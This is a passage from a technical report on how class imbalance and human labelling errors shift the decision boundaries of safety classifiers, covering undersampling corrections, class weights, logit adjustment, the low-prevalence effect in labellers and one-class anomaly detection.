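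When a model has the wrong form, weighting may turn the boundary as well as shift it. For example, a straight boundary can only approximate a curved frontier, and weighting changes which part of the frontier it follows most closely.

### Recovering the true probability

A classifier trained on undersampled data gives probabilities that are too high, but a short formula corrects them. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Let β be the share of safe examples that the engineer keeps (it has nothing to do with the slope β of the previous section). Imagine a large group of cases that look exactly alike, of which a share p is unsafe. Undersampling keeps all the unsafe ones, so their amount stays at p, while the safe ones shrink from 1 − p to β(1 − p). The share of unsafe cases in what remains is

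p_s = p / [p + β(1 − p)]

Solving for p gives the true probability:

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1)

The true odds are β times the odds after undersampling. For logistic regression, this means adding ln β to the intercept, which is also Wang's correction.

Suppose an engineer keeps 1% of the safe examples, so β = 0.01. A case on the boundary has p_s = 0.5, and its true probability is 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1%. At the default threshold, the classifier therefore flags everything with a true risk above about 1%. A case it rates at 90% has a true risk of about 8%, and the true risk reaches about 50% only at a rating of 99%.

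The formula requires that the discarded safe examples were chosen at random and that the model's p_s is accurate for the undersampled data. Many engineers instead use *Platt's scaling*, which fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that this can fail. They say it may be suitable only if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. Otherwise, they recommend fitting a flexible curve to the model's log-odds.

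### An unstated price

After undersampling that keeps a fraction β of the safe examples, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of β/(1 + β). By the expected-cost formula, this threshold is right if a miss is 1/β times as bad as a false alarm. Keeping 1% of the safe examples is therefore equivalent to treating a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Balancing the classes when 1% of examples are unsafe implies a ratio of 99, as does judging the classifier by balanced accuracy.

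That trade-off may be reasonable when a miss means a fire or a plane crash, but it can also mean far too many false alarms. Suppose that in the two-bell-curve example a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 10. Balancing puts the boundary at 0, where the total loss is about 1,730 per 10,000 cases. The loss is about 720 at the best boundary, 1.15, and about 900 at the uncorrected boundary, 2.30. Flagging nothing gives a loss of 1,000. Balancing is the worst of the four, although it catches the most unsafe cases. It beats the uncorrected boundary only if a miss is at least about 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

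Engineers can also correct for the same imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) describes a test with 100 classes of images, in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The researchers combined their own training method with balanced resampling, logit adjustment (which changes the scores according to how common each class is), or both. Adding resampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26% to 31%, but lowered it from 62% to 49% on the most common classes and from 47% to 45% overall. In a two-class problem where the rare class makes up 1% of examples, two full corrections would multiply the odds by 99 twice, as if a miss were as bad as 9,801 false alarms.

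### Why class weights fade

Large neural networks can often classify every training example correctly. After that point, training can still reduce the penalties by making all the scores more extreme. For a high score s, the penalty on an unsafe example is approximately e^(−s). A weight of 100 makes it 100e^(−s), which is about e^(−(s − 4.6)). The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the score, so a weighted unsafe example needs a score of 14.6 to have the same penalty as an unweighted one with a score of 10.

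Training settles roughly where the nearest examples on the two sides have similar penalties. When the nearest safe examples score −10, the nearest unsafe ones score about 14.6, so they are about one and a half times as far from the boundary. But the difference stays at 4.6 as the scores grow. Once the safe examples score −1,000, the unsafe ones score about 1,004.6, and the boundary is practically halfway between them, where it would have been without any weights. The effect of copying unsafe examples fades for the same reason.

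Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 across several tasks and types of network. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough further training, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal explanation for this based on how training widens the margin.

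Anything that keeps the scores from growing can preserve some of the effect of class weights. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization, which penalises large coefficients, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Class weights are therefore an unreliable way to express how bad a miss is. A nominal weight of 100 could have its full effect, almost none, or anything in between, depending on the regularization and on when training stops.

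Undersampling doesn't fade in this way. The discarded examples are gone, so they no longer hold the boundary back.

### Adding a constant to the scores

*Logit adjustment* compensates for rarity by changing the scores directly, usually by subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's score. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applied it to photographs of snakes, where the most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had five. A full adjustment raises the rarest species' score by about 7.2 relative to the most common. With two classes, the rarer making up 1% of the data, the relative change is 4.6, the same as moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01.

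Engineers can shift the boundary by adding a constant to the model's scores, either after training or inside the loss. Only the shift made after training is sure to last, because no training steps follow to undo it. Like a class weight, a constant inside the loss has a fixed effect, which becomes negligible as the scores grow during training.

The logarithmic rule gives the right shift when the probabilities are accurate, but a network that has fitted its training data perfectly may produce very extreme scores. If new unsafe cases score around −30, adding 4.6 still leaves nearly all of them classified as safe. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, find that in their model the best shift for a class is proportional to the number of its examples, not to its logarithm. Choosing the shift by testing on held-out cases is safer than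 relying on either rule.

### Unequal margins

A wider margin for the unsafe class can keep its effect through long training if it is set as a ratio to the safe class's margin. For example, the loss can require unsafe examples to score ten times as far from the boundary as safe ones. This ratio matters just as much when all the scores are large.

*Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known loss that gives rarer classes larger margins. In its theory, each class's margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of its number of examples, so with 100 unsafe and 10,000 safe examples, the unsafe margin is about 3.2 times the safe one. In Mor and Carmon's model, the best ratio for the same data is about 100, and the square-root rule from Lyu and colleagues' theory suggests a ratio in between. These theories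 disagree and make different assumptions, which is another reason to tune the correction on held-out data. Mor and Carmon also point out that Cao and colleagues' loss adds a constant to the score, and the effect of that constant fades if the scores can grow without limit.

Mor and Carmon's model allows a comparison of the corrections. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions, and training continues until the classifier fits every training example. With ten unsafe and 100 safe examples, a signal strength of 0.5 on their scale for both classes, and a freely learned intercept, their formulas give the following error rates on new cases.

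| Correction | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, class weights or copies | close to 100% | close to 0% |
| Keeping only 10 safe examples | 13% | 13% |
| Best unequal margins | 7% | 7% |
| Best shift after training | 7% | 7% |

Undersampling fixes the classifier but discards what it could have learned from the other 90 safe examples. Unequal margins and a shift after training give the same result here, as expected from Lyu and colleagues' proof. With more than two classes, these two methods can differ. Shifts do better when all classes are equally easy to recognise, and margins can do better when the rare classes have the stronger signals.

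Another correction, *class-dependent temperature*, has no effect on the boundary when there are only two classes. During training, it divides each class's score by a constant specific to that class. The classifier calculates one score for "unsafe" and another for "safe", and picks the class with the larger score. The loss depends only on the difference between the two divided scores, so the solution with the smallest weights makes the "unsafe" score a positive multiple of a single quantity v and the "safe" score a negative multiple of it. The constants change the size of these multiples, but the "unsafe" score is still larger exactly where v is positive. Mor and Carmon prove that the boundary is the same widest-margin boundary as without the correction.

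This seems to contradict *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021), in which Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues prove that multiplying scores widens the rare class's margin late in training. According to Mor and Carmon, the two-class loss in that proof is actually the one with unequal margins. Multiplying scores can also backfire before the network has fitted its unsafe examples. According to *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024), rare examples are then likely to be on the wrong side of the boundary. A factor below 1 moves their negative scores closer to zero, which reduces the penalty for misclassifying them.

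Mor and Carmon tested their predictions on image data with as few as five examples in the rarest class. The predictions held fairly well when the features were fixed and only the classifier was trained. When they retrained a whole network, the results only partly matched the predictions, and class-dependent temperature did about as well as unequal margins. Their training runs were also much shorter than the theory assumes. The table is therefore a better guide to training a new last layer than to training a whole network.

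### The case against routine rebalancing

The harm from rebalancing is clearest in medical risk models, because doctors use the probabilities themselves. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues built models that used a patient's age and two features of her ovarian tumour to predict whether it was malignant. Of the 3,369 women in their data, 20% had a malignant tumour. They trained models on the original data, on undersampled data, on data with copies of malignant cases added, and on data with interpolated malignant cases added.

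All the models ranked patients about equally well. Given one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, they assigned the first a higher risk 79% to 80% of the time. But the rebalanced models overestimated the odds of cancer roughly fourfold. This is almost exactly what the undersampling formula predicts, since balancing 518 malignant and 2,177 benign training cases multiplies the odds by 4.2.

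With a threshold of 0.5, a model trained on the original data missed 69% of malignant tumours and raised false alarms on 4% of benign ones. Rebalancing the data gave miss rates of 25% to 31% and false-alarm rates of 22% to 26%, and so did lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data. But rebalancing also inflated the predicted probabilities, which does harm when doctors take them literally. If doctors had operated on everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, using the rebalanced models would have been worse than operating on nobody, given the weight that threshold implies for a missed cancer relative to an unnecessary operation.

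In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with 1% prevalence, the rebalanced models overestimated the odds about 90-fold or more. Correcting the intercept afterwards fixed this in nearly all scenarios, but rebalancing never improved the median ranking performance, and undersampling often worsened it. The study covered only logistic regression and prevalences of 1% or higher.

Some other kinds of classifier can also cope without rebalancing. In *Benchmarking Binary Classifiers Under Class Imbalance Without Rebalancing Techniques*, Nawaz, Ahmad and Khan (2025) took 19 data sets and removed more and more of the rare examples, sometimes leaving only one. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers became unreliable once fewer than a quarter of the rare examples remained. CatBoost, which combines many small trees, held up better, and TabPFN, a transformer network for tabular data,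 was the most robust. On artificial data, most methods ranked cases well even with a single rare example when a straight line could easily separate the classes, but nearly all deteriorated sharply when the classes formed a chequerboard-like pattern.

This benchmark is weaker evidence against rebalancing than it may appear. Its main results measure how well the classifiers rank cases, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so a classifier could score well and still miss almost every unsafe case at a threshold of 0.5. The results also don't compare each classifier directly with a rebalanced version of itself. They suggest, though, that choosing a better classifier can matter more than correcting a poor one.

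### The case for rebalancing

Rebalancing is most useful when it improves the ranking, because changing the threshold cannot do that. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues show how undersampling might. If only 1% of safe examples are kept (β = 0.01), true risks of 1% and 2% become 50% and 67%, so a gap of one percentage point grows to 17. But the estimates also become noisier because the model has less data. Undersampling helps where the gaps grow more than the noise. In a simulation with 5% unsafe cases, fully balancing the classes met this condition for 89% of test cases. For those cases, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.75.

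Logistic regression of the right form shouldn't benefit in this way, because undersampling only adds a constant to its log-odds, which doesn't change the ranking. This fits what van den Goorbergh and colleagues found. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues themselves conclude that the average effect is hard to predict, because it varies with the data and even from case to case. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* surveys the clinical literature and reports similarly mixed results. It describes one study in which a variant of oversampling improved the detection of rare deaths after surgery, and another in which resampling made some algorithms appear to rank cases better but often made them overpredict.

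For deep networks, the timing of a correction may also matter. Cao and colleagues first train without class weights so that the network can learn useful features, then add the weights. They report that this avoids some of the complications of weighting from the start. Undersampling can be worthwhile just because it reduces the computation needed for training, if someone corrects the probabilities afterwards.

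### When moving the threshold is enough

A new threshold is enough if the scores rank unsafe cases above safe ones on held-out data. An engineer can check this by training with and without rebalancing and comparing the rankings. If they are about equally good, the uncorrected model is the better choice, because its probabilities need less correction and its threshold shows how much weight a miss is given. If rebalancing improves the ranking, it is worth keeping, but the threshold should still be set using corrected probabilities or held-out cases at their natural prevalence.

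If the ranking is poor either way, the engineer needs better features, a different classifier or more unsafe examples. Even a good ranking can be misleading when the held-out unsafe cases are few and resemble the training ones. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes the examples in each class have the same distribution in use as in training, which is hard to ensure for a class with only a few examples.

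## Do people overlook rare failures when labelling, and does the boundary inherit this?

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. People usually decide which training examples count as unsafe, and many experiments show that people who expect a target to be rare miss a larger share of the targets. A model trained on labels that miss unsafe examples underestimates the risk, so its boundary is more permissive than the engineers intended. People can also see failures where there are none, particularly when nobody tells them whether their answers are right.

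### What missed labels do to the boundary

The label-miss rate, e, is the share of truly unsafe training cases that somebody labelled safe. Suppose first that these misses are random, so that labellers overlook mild and severe failures equally often. In a large group of cases that look exactly alike, a share p is unsafe, but only a share (1 − e) × p carries an unsafe label. With enough data, the model learns this smaller number as the risk. If engineers then flag every case with a learned risk above t, they are really flagging the cases whose true risk exceeds

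t / (1 − e)

If labellers overlook 30% of failures (e = 0.3), a threshold of 0.01 on the learned risk is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.014 on the true risk. In the two-bell-curve example, with 1% prevalence and a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this moves the boundary from 0 to 0.18 and raises the miss rate from about 16% to about 21%. At a threshold of 0.5, the same labelling errors raise the miss rate from 90% to 96%. If labellers overlook more than half of the failures, the learned risk never reaches 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

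Random misses don't affect the ranking, because the learned risk still rises whenever the true risk does. They shift the boundary without changing its orientation, so an engineer who knows e can correct for them by lowering the threshold to t × (1 − e), which is 0.007 here. Finding e is laborious because somebody has to recheck cases labelled safe, and in this example only about 3 in 1,000 of those hide a failure. It can be easier to choose the threshold by the share of held-out failures it misses. That measured share is accurate when labellers miss failures at random, because the failures they catch are then a fair sample of all failures.

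Neither remedy works if labellers overlook mainly the borderline cases. Suppose they catch every failure except the mildest 30%, those with x below 0.48. A flexible model with plenty of data then learns that the risk below 0.48 is zero, so a threshold of 0.01 misses all of those failures, and lowering it doesn't help. The relevant e is the label-miss rate near the boundary, which can be far higher than the average.

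The table compares the three situations at a threshold of 0.01. The last column gives the miss rate an engineer would measure on test cases labelled by the same people.

| Labels | Boundary | True miss rate | False-alarm rate | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 30% of failures missed at random | 0.18 | 21% | 12% | 21% |
| Mildest 30% of failures missed | 0.48 | 30% | 7% | 0% |

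In the last row the system looks perfect, because the test set counts every failure it misses as a safe case.

Missed labels can also rotate the boundary if labellers notice one kind of failure more than another. In the gripper example, if people spotted every crushed object but few of the dropped ones, the learned slope would tilt towards high force. Labels can also be missing because nobody checked the case, which is a common problem in fraud detection.

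### People miss more when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for targets in displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists who screen for breast cancer. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed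 cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at the hospital.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful. A cleaner comparison would require either thousands of normal mammograms in the laboratory or an implausible number of cancers in the clinic.

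Airport screeners show the same pattern, according to several studies that Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Game players have less at stake than screeners, and some of the rarest items may have been harder to see. But if the pattern holds for labelling, the label-miss rate is highest for the rarest kinds of failure. Weiss's drawings showed that these are also the kinds for which a few wrong labels can erase the boundary.

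### Slips and stricter standards

Whether the failures people miss are random or borderline depends on why they miss them. One possibility is that they see the failure but answer too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 adults to look for tools among up to 18 everyday objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools they missed.

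| Displays with a tool | No correction possible | Correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, about as many as the first. They had evidently noticed many of the tools just after answering. After pressing "absent" dozens of times in a row, people press it again out of habit. An undo button is therefore a simple improvement to a labelling tool, but it won't prevent every miss. Caruso and colleagues cite a later study by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe in which people frequently missed some types of rare target even though they could correct their answers. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explain misses in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, but the mammography study later found that rarity still had a large effect there.

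Other misses come from lapses of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts, based on a search experiment with 60 people. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, showed people the same displays twice and found that they mostly didn't miss the same targets again, so the errors depended more on chance than on the display. Lapses like these resemble the random misses in the formula, and a second labeller would catch many of them.

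The remaining explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a target. Psychologists measure this with the *criterion*, how readily someone answers "present", and distinguish it from *sensitivity*, how well they can tell targets from everything else. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. They call this shift conservative, but in the safety sense it is permissive. Its direction is much more certain than its size. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

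Misses that come from a stricter standard for calling a case unsafe are the harmful kind, because they remove the borderline failures. Such a standard is still sensible for someone who wants to make few errors. In the two-bell-curve example at 1% prevalence, a labeller who sees only x and minimises errors would call a case unsafe only beyond 2.30, and would miss 90% of failures. Engineers could not then choose a different trade-off by changing the model's threshold, because the model would have learned that cases below 2.30 are safe.

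The evidence doesn't show how many labelling errors come from lapses and how many from stricter standards. Search tasks, in which labellers look for a clear target among many objects, allow more lapses. Labellers who judge one ambiguous item at a time, such as a cell or a comment, have less to overlook, so their standard probably matters more.

### When people widen the category instead

Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect in 2018 and called it *prevalence-induced concept change*. They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Likewise, people judged more of the neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more of the ambiguous research proposals unethical when unethical ones became rare.

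Labellers who do this add false unsafe labels to the data. Let f be the share of safe cases that they label unsafe, again at random. The learned risk is then (1 − e) × p + f × (1 − p), and a threshold of t acts at a true risk of

(t − f) / (1 − e − f)

With a threshold of 0.01 and 30% of failures missed, an f of 0.3% cancels the shift. At 1% prevalence, this means 30 false unsafe labels among 10,000 cases, the same as the number of missed failures. If f reaches 1%, every case has a learned risk of at least 1%, and the system flags everything. Many teams could be tempted to recheck only the cases labelled unsafe, since there are few of them. Rechecking them removes the false unsafe labels but leaves the missed failures, so the remaining errors all make the boundary more permissive.

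Whether people tighten or widen a category seems to depend mainly on feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, to judge whether images of white blood cells showed *blasts*, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. In each part of the experiment, half of the first 120 images showed blasts, but only 20% of the next 240 did. The participants weren't told about the change. Only one of the two parts included feedback after every image on whether they had been right.

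When blasts became rarer, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they were given feedback. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that people try to balance misses against false alarms. When targets become rare, people learn from feedback that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they report fewer targets. People without feedback can judge prevalence only from their own answers, and if they keep answering "no", they may start to suspect that they are too strict.

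Novices who had the feedback part first kept their strict standard in the next part, even though half of the images again showed blasts and they no longer got feedback. Training labellers at a realistic, very low prevalence could therefore bias their later labelling.

In the 2026 meta-analysis, the shift towards "absent" was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial than in those that gave none. Caruso and colleagues therefore think laboratory studies may overstate the effect in real searches, where people rarely find out at once whether they were right. But the shift can also occur without feedback if people know that targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback but announced before each set of trials whether prevalence would be high, medium or low. The radiologists in the mammography study knew from experience how rare cancer is.

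The role of expertise is less clear. In the blood-cell study, the professionals' criterion shifted less than the novices' did. When the professionals began without feedback, they already leaned towards "no blast" although half of the images showed one, perhaps because blasts are rarer in their normal work. *Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern when it tested doctors and medical students on two sets of 50 hip X-rays, with fractures in 80% of one set and 20% of the other. The experts, defined as radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians, missed 20% of the fractures when fractures were common and 24% when they were rare, while everyone else's miss rate fell from 28% to 25%.

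Nobody received the correct answers until after the test, so the experts may have relied on what they knew about fractures while the others widened the category. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.04) and neither group's change was significant. The meta-analysis found no reliable effect of expertise on the criterion, so experienced labellers can't be relied on to prevent a shift.

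These results suggest that labellers are most likely to miss borderline failures when they know that failures are rare or keep getting corrected on mostly safe cases. When the category is vague and labellers get no feedback, false unsafe labels may be the bigger problem. With images of blood cells and other realistic images, though, removing feedback has usually eliminated the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

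### Larger crowds can make it worse

Companies usually ask several people to label each item and take the majority answer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested whether this helps by reanalysing two earlier experiments in which 96 students classified blood cells. The students knew what share of the cells in each block were blasts. When the share was 10%, a single student missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and a majority of several students missed more. When it was 25%, the other low share tested, larger groups missed fewer.

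Majority voting removes random lapses but makes misses on borderline cases more consistent, and those misses do the most harm. If each person recognises a blast with probability r, independently of the others, a majority of three recognises it with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), which is higher than r only if r is above one half. The effect of voting therefore depends on the image. A majority of seven recognises a blast 87% of the time in an easy image where 70% of people would recognise it, but only 13% of the time in a hard image where 30% would.

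Epping and colleagues describe this as a problem of correlated errors. People who face the same low prevalence adopt similar standards and make errors on the same items, so adding labellers helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

### An experiment on a labelling platform

To find out what would help, Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images needed labels, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were test images with known answers, which the platform used to give feedback and rank the competitors. The labellers couldn't tell which type an image was until the feedback appeared.

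The researchers randomly assigned the platform's users to four groups, and 290 people completed enough images to be included. In two groups, 20% of the test images showed blasts, as in the rest of the stream, and in the other two 50% did. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability with a slider. The researchers then averaged nine randomly chosen answers for each image and used the averages to train neural networks that had already learned from a large collection of everyday photographs. They tested the networks on images not used in training and compared the networks' answers with the true labels, which came from specialists.

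The table shows what share of blasts people and networks missed when 20% of the test images were blasts.

| Source of the label | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| One person answering yes or no | 35–40% |
| Nine people answering yes or no | 28% |
| Network trained on those nine-person labels | 24% |
| Nine people's probabilities, each person's answers recalibrated | about 55% |
| The same, with the average recalibrated too | about 9% |

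The network missed almost as many blasts as the labels did. One likely reason for the small improvement is that a network can't reproduce errors that have no visible pattern. If people overlook an obvious blast by chance, the network still learns from similar images that such cells are blasts. The experiment didn't include a network trained on the true labels, so some of the 24% could be due to how hard the images are. But all the networks were trained on the same images, and their miss rates largely followed those of the labels, which is good evidence that the boundary inherits the labellers' standard.

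Balanced feedback lowered the miss rate and raised the false-alarm rate for individuals, crowds and networks alike. The images that needed labels were the same in every group, so the mix of test images alone changed how people judged the rest. With 20% blasts among the test images, crowds that gave probabilities also missed fewer blasts than crowds that answered yes or no, because people who thought a blast was possible but unlikely could still raise the average.

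*Recalibration* gave the best result. It converts each probability into log-odds, multiplies them by one constant and adds another. The constants come from the test images, where the right answers are known. Recalibrating each person separately raised individuals' misses to 58%. A person who is unsure and knows that only 20% of cells are blasts will rarely be justified in giving a probability above 50%. Averaging nine such cautious answers gives another cautious answer, even though nine people's mild suspicions together are strong evidence. About three quarters of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% were blasts.

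Recalibrating the average corrected this. The crowd then missed only about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. Recalibration keeps the images in the same order if the multiplying constant is positive, so it amounts to lowering the cut-off on the average. The crowd had evidently already ranked the images well. Networks trained on the recalibrated labels had the lowest miss rate of those in the 20% condition, although their probabilities were less accurate than the labels themselves.

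A prevalence of 20% is far from rare. At 1%, the same error rates would make more than three quarters of the unsafe labels wrong. Among 10,000 cases with 100 failures, labellers who miss 9% of failures and raise false alarms on 3% of safe cases would label 91 failures and 297 safe cases as unsafe. A model trained on these labels with a threshold of 0.01 would flag everything. Such a project would need a second check of the cases labelled unsafe.

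Other attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have had mixed success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Jeremy Wolfe's group, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting bursts of common targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), scattering known targets through the task, with feedback after each, also reduced misses. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often that kind appeared among the known targets. Test images with known failures may therefore do little to help labellers catch other kinds of failure.

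### When automatic cleaning removes the failures

Engineers also search for label errors automatically. A typical method trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and flags any existing label to which the model gives a low probability. This works badly for a rare class, because the model can give a low probability even to a correct unsafe label.

Suppose that, in the two-bell-curve example, 100 of 10,000 cases are failures and labellers have missed 30 of them at random. A simple rule for finding the errors is to question every label to which the model gives a probability below 50%. An alternative is to question a safe label if the case's predicted risk is at least the average among cases labelled unsafe, and an unsafe label if the predicted risk is no higher than the average among cases labelled safe. The table assumes that the model has learned the risks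 in the labelled data exactly.

| Rule | Correct unsafe labels questioned (of 70) | Missed failures found (of 30) | Correct safe labels questioned (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label less likely than not | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with class averages | 10 | 9 | 64 |

An engineer who deleted every example that the first rule flags would have only three unsafe examples left, all extreme. The new boundary would lie at about 2.76 and miss 96% of failures, however low the threshold. Overall accuracy on the cleaned data would look excellent.

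The second rule does much less damage. A person could recheck all the labels it marks as suspect, fewer than 90, and correct nine missed failures. But all nine have an x above 1.48, well inside the region that a threshold of 0.01 already flags. The missed failures near the boundary remain labelled safe, so a flexible model's boundary stays at 0.18.

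## Where does the boundary fall when a model learns from safe examples only?

When unsafe examples are few and some are mislabelled, one option is to train without them. A *one-class method* learns the region that safe examples occupy and treats everything outside it as unsafe. Because it uses no unsafe examples, their rarity cannot push the boundary towards the unsafe class. However, the boundary is conservative only towards cases that look unusual, so the method rejects safe cases that are merely new and accepts failures that look like ordinary operation. Engineers can choose the false-alarm rate in advance, but the miss rate depends on failures that are absent from the training data.

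### Drawing a boundary around the safe examples

The simplest one-class boundary is the edge of a *density level set*. The density p(x) measures how common safe cases are around a point x, and the method flags a case when p(x) is at or below a threshold τ. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that the method relies on a *concentration assumption* that most safe cases fit into a small part of the space of possible inputs. Unsafe cases can lie anywhere else, in a single group or scattered.

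In the two-bell-curve example, safe cases centre on −1, and the level set that excludes 5% of them runs from −2.96 to 0.96. Half of the false alarms come from the lower end, where unsafe cases almost never occur. Without unsafe examples, nothing in the training data indicates that danger lies only at the upper end. The table compares this level set with a boundary that excludes only the upper end and has the same false-alarm rate.

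| False-alarm rate | Region treated as safe | Miss rate, one-class | Miss rate, boundary facing the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −2.41 to 0.41 | 28% | 16% |
| 5% | −2.96 to 0.96 | 48% | 36% |
| 1% | −3.58 to 1.58 | 72% | 63% |

This calculation does not depend on prevalence. The boundary that minimises error at 1% prevalence misses 90% of unsafe cases. All three one-class boundaries are less permissive than that one, but they are still worse than a boundary with the right orientation.

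Flagging both unusually high and unusually low values helps when failures occur at both extremes. In the gripper example, where logistic regression couldn't catch drops, a level set with 5% false alarms flags any force more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average, which includes the crushed objects at +2 and the dropped one at −2.

Estimating a density is difficult when each case has many measurements, so two classic methods look directly for the region where safe examples lie. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues propose what became known as the *one-class support vector machine* in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. It uses a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two cases are, to place the examples in a space with more dimensions. It then looks for a flat boundary that separates most of the safe examples from the origin and is as far from the origin as possible.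 In the space of the original measurements, this boundary can curve around the examples.

In a one-class support vector machine, the parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls what fraction of the training examples the boundary may leave outside. The scikit-learn documentation page *scikits.learn.svm.OneClassSVM* defines ν as an upper bound on the fraction of training errors and a lower bound on the fraction of *support vectors*, the examples that determine where the boundary lies. With 1,000 safe examples and a ν of 0.05, at most 50 fall outside and at least 50 determine the boundary. Since all the training examples are safe, every training error is a false alarm, so ν does not limit how many unsafe examples fall inside the boundary. The default is 0.5, which allows the boundary to exclude up to half of the safe examples.

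The other method, *support vector data description* (Tax and Duin, 2004), encloses the safe examples in the smallest possible sphere, while allowing some outliers to fall outside it. Kernels can give the boundary other shapes, and with the widely used Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent.

Tax and Duin (2001) describe a difficulty that both methods share. The examples lie on only one side of the boundary, so it is hard to decide how tightly it should fit in each direction. The problem gets worse as the number of measurements grows. Suppose the two-bell-curve example has extra measurements that follow the same bell curve for safe and unsafe cases. The smallest region that holds 95% of safe cases is then a ball, and most of its surface lies in directions that don't separate safe cases from unsafe ones. This region misses 48% of unsafe cases with one measurement, 79% with ten and 91%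 with a hundred. A classifier built with knowledge of which measurement matters would miss 36% in each case.

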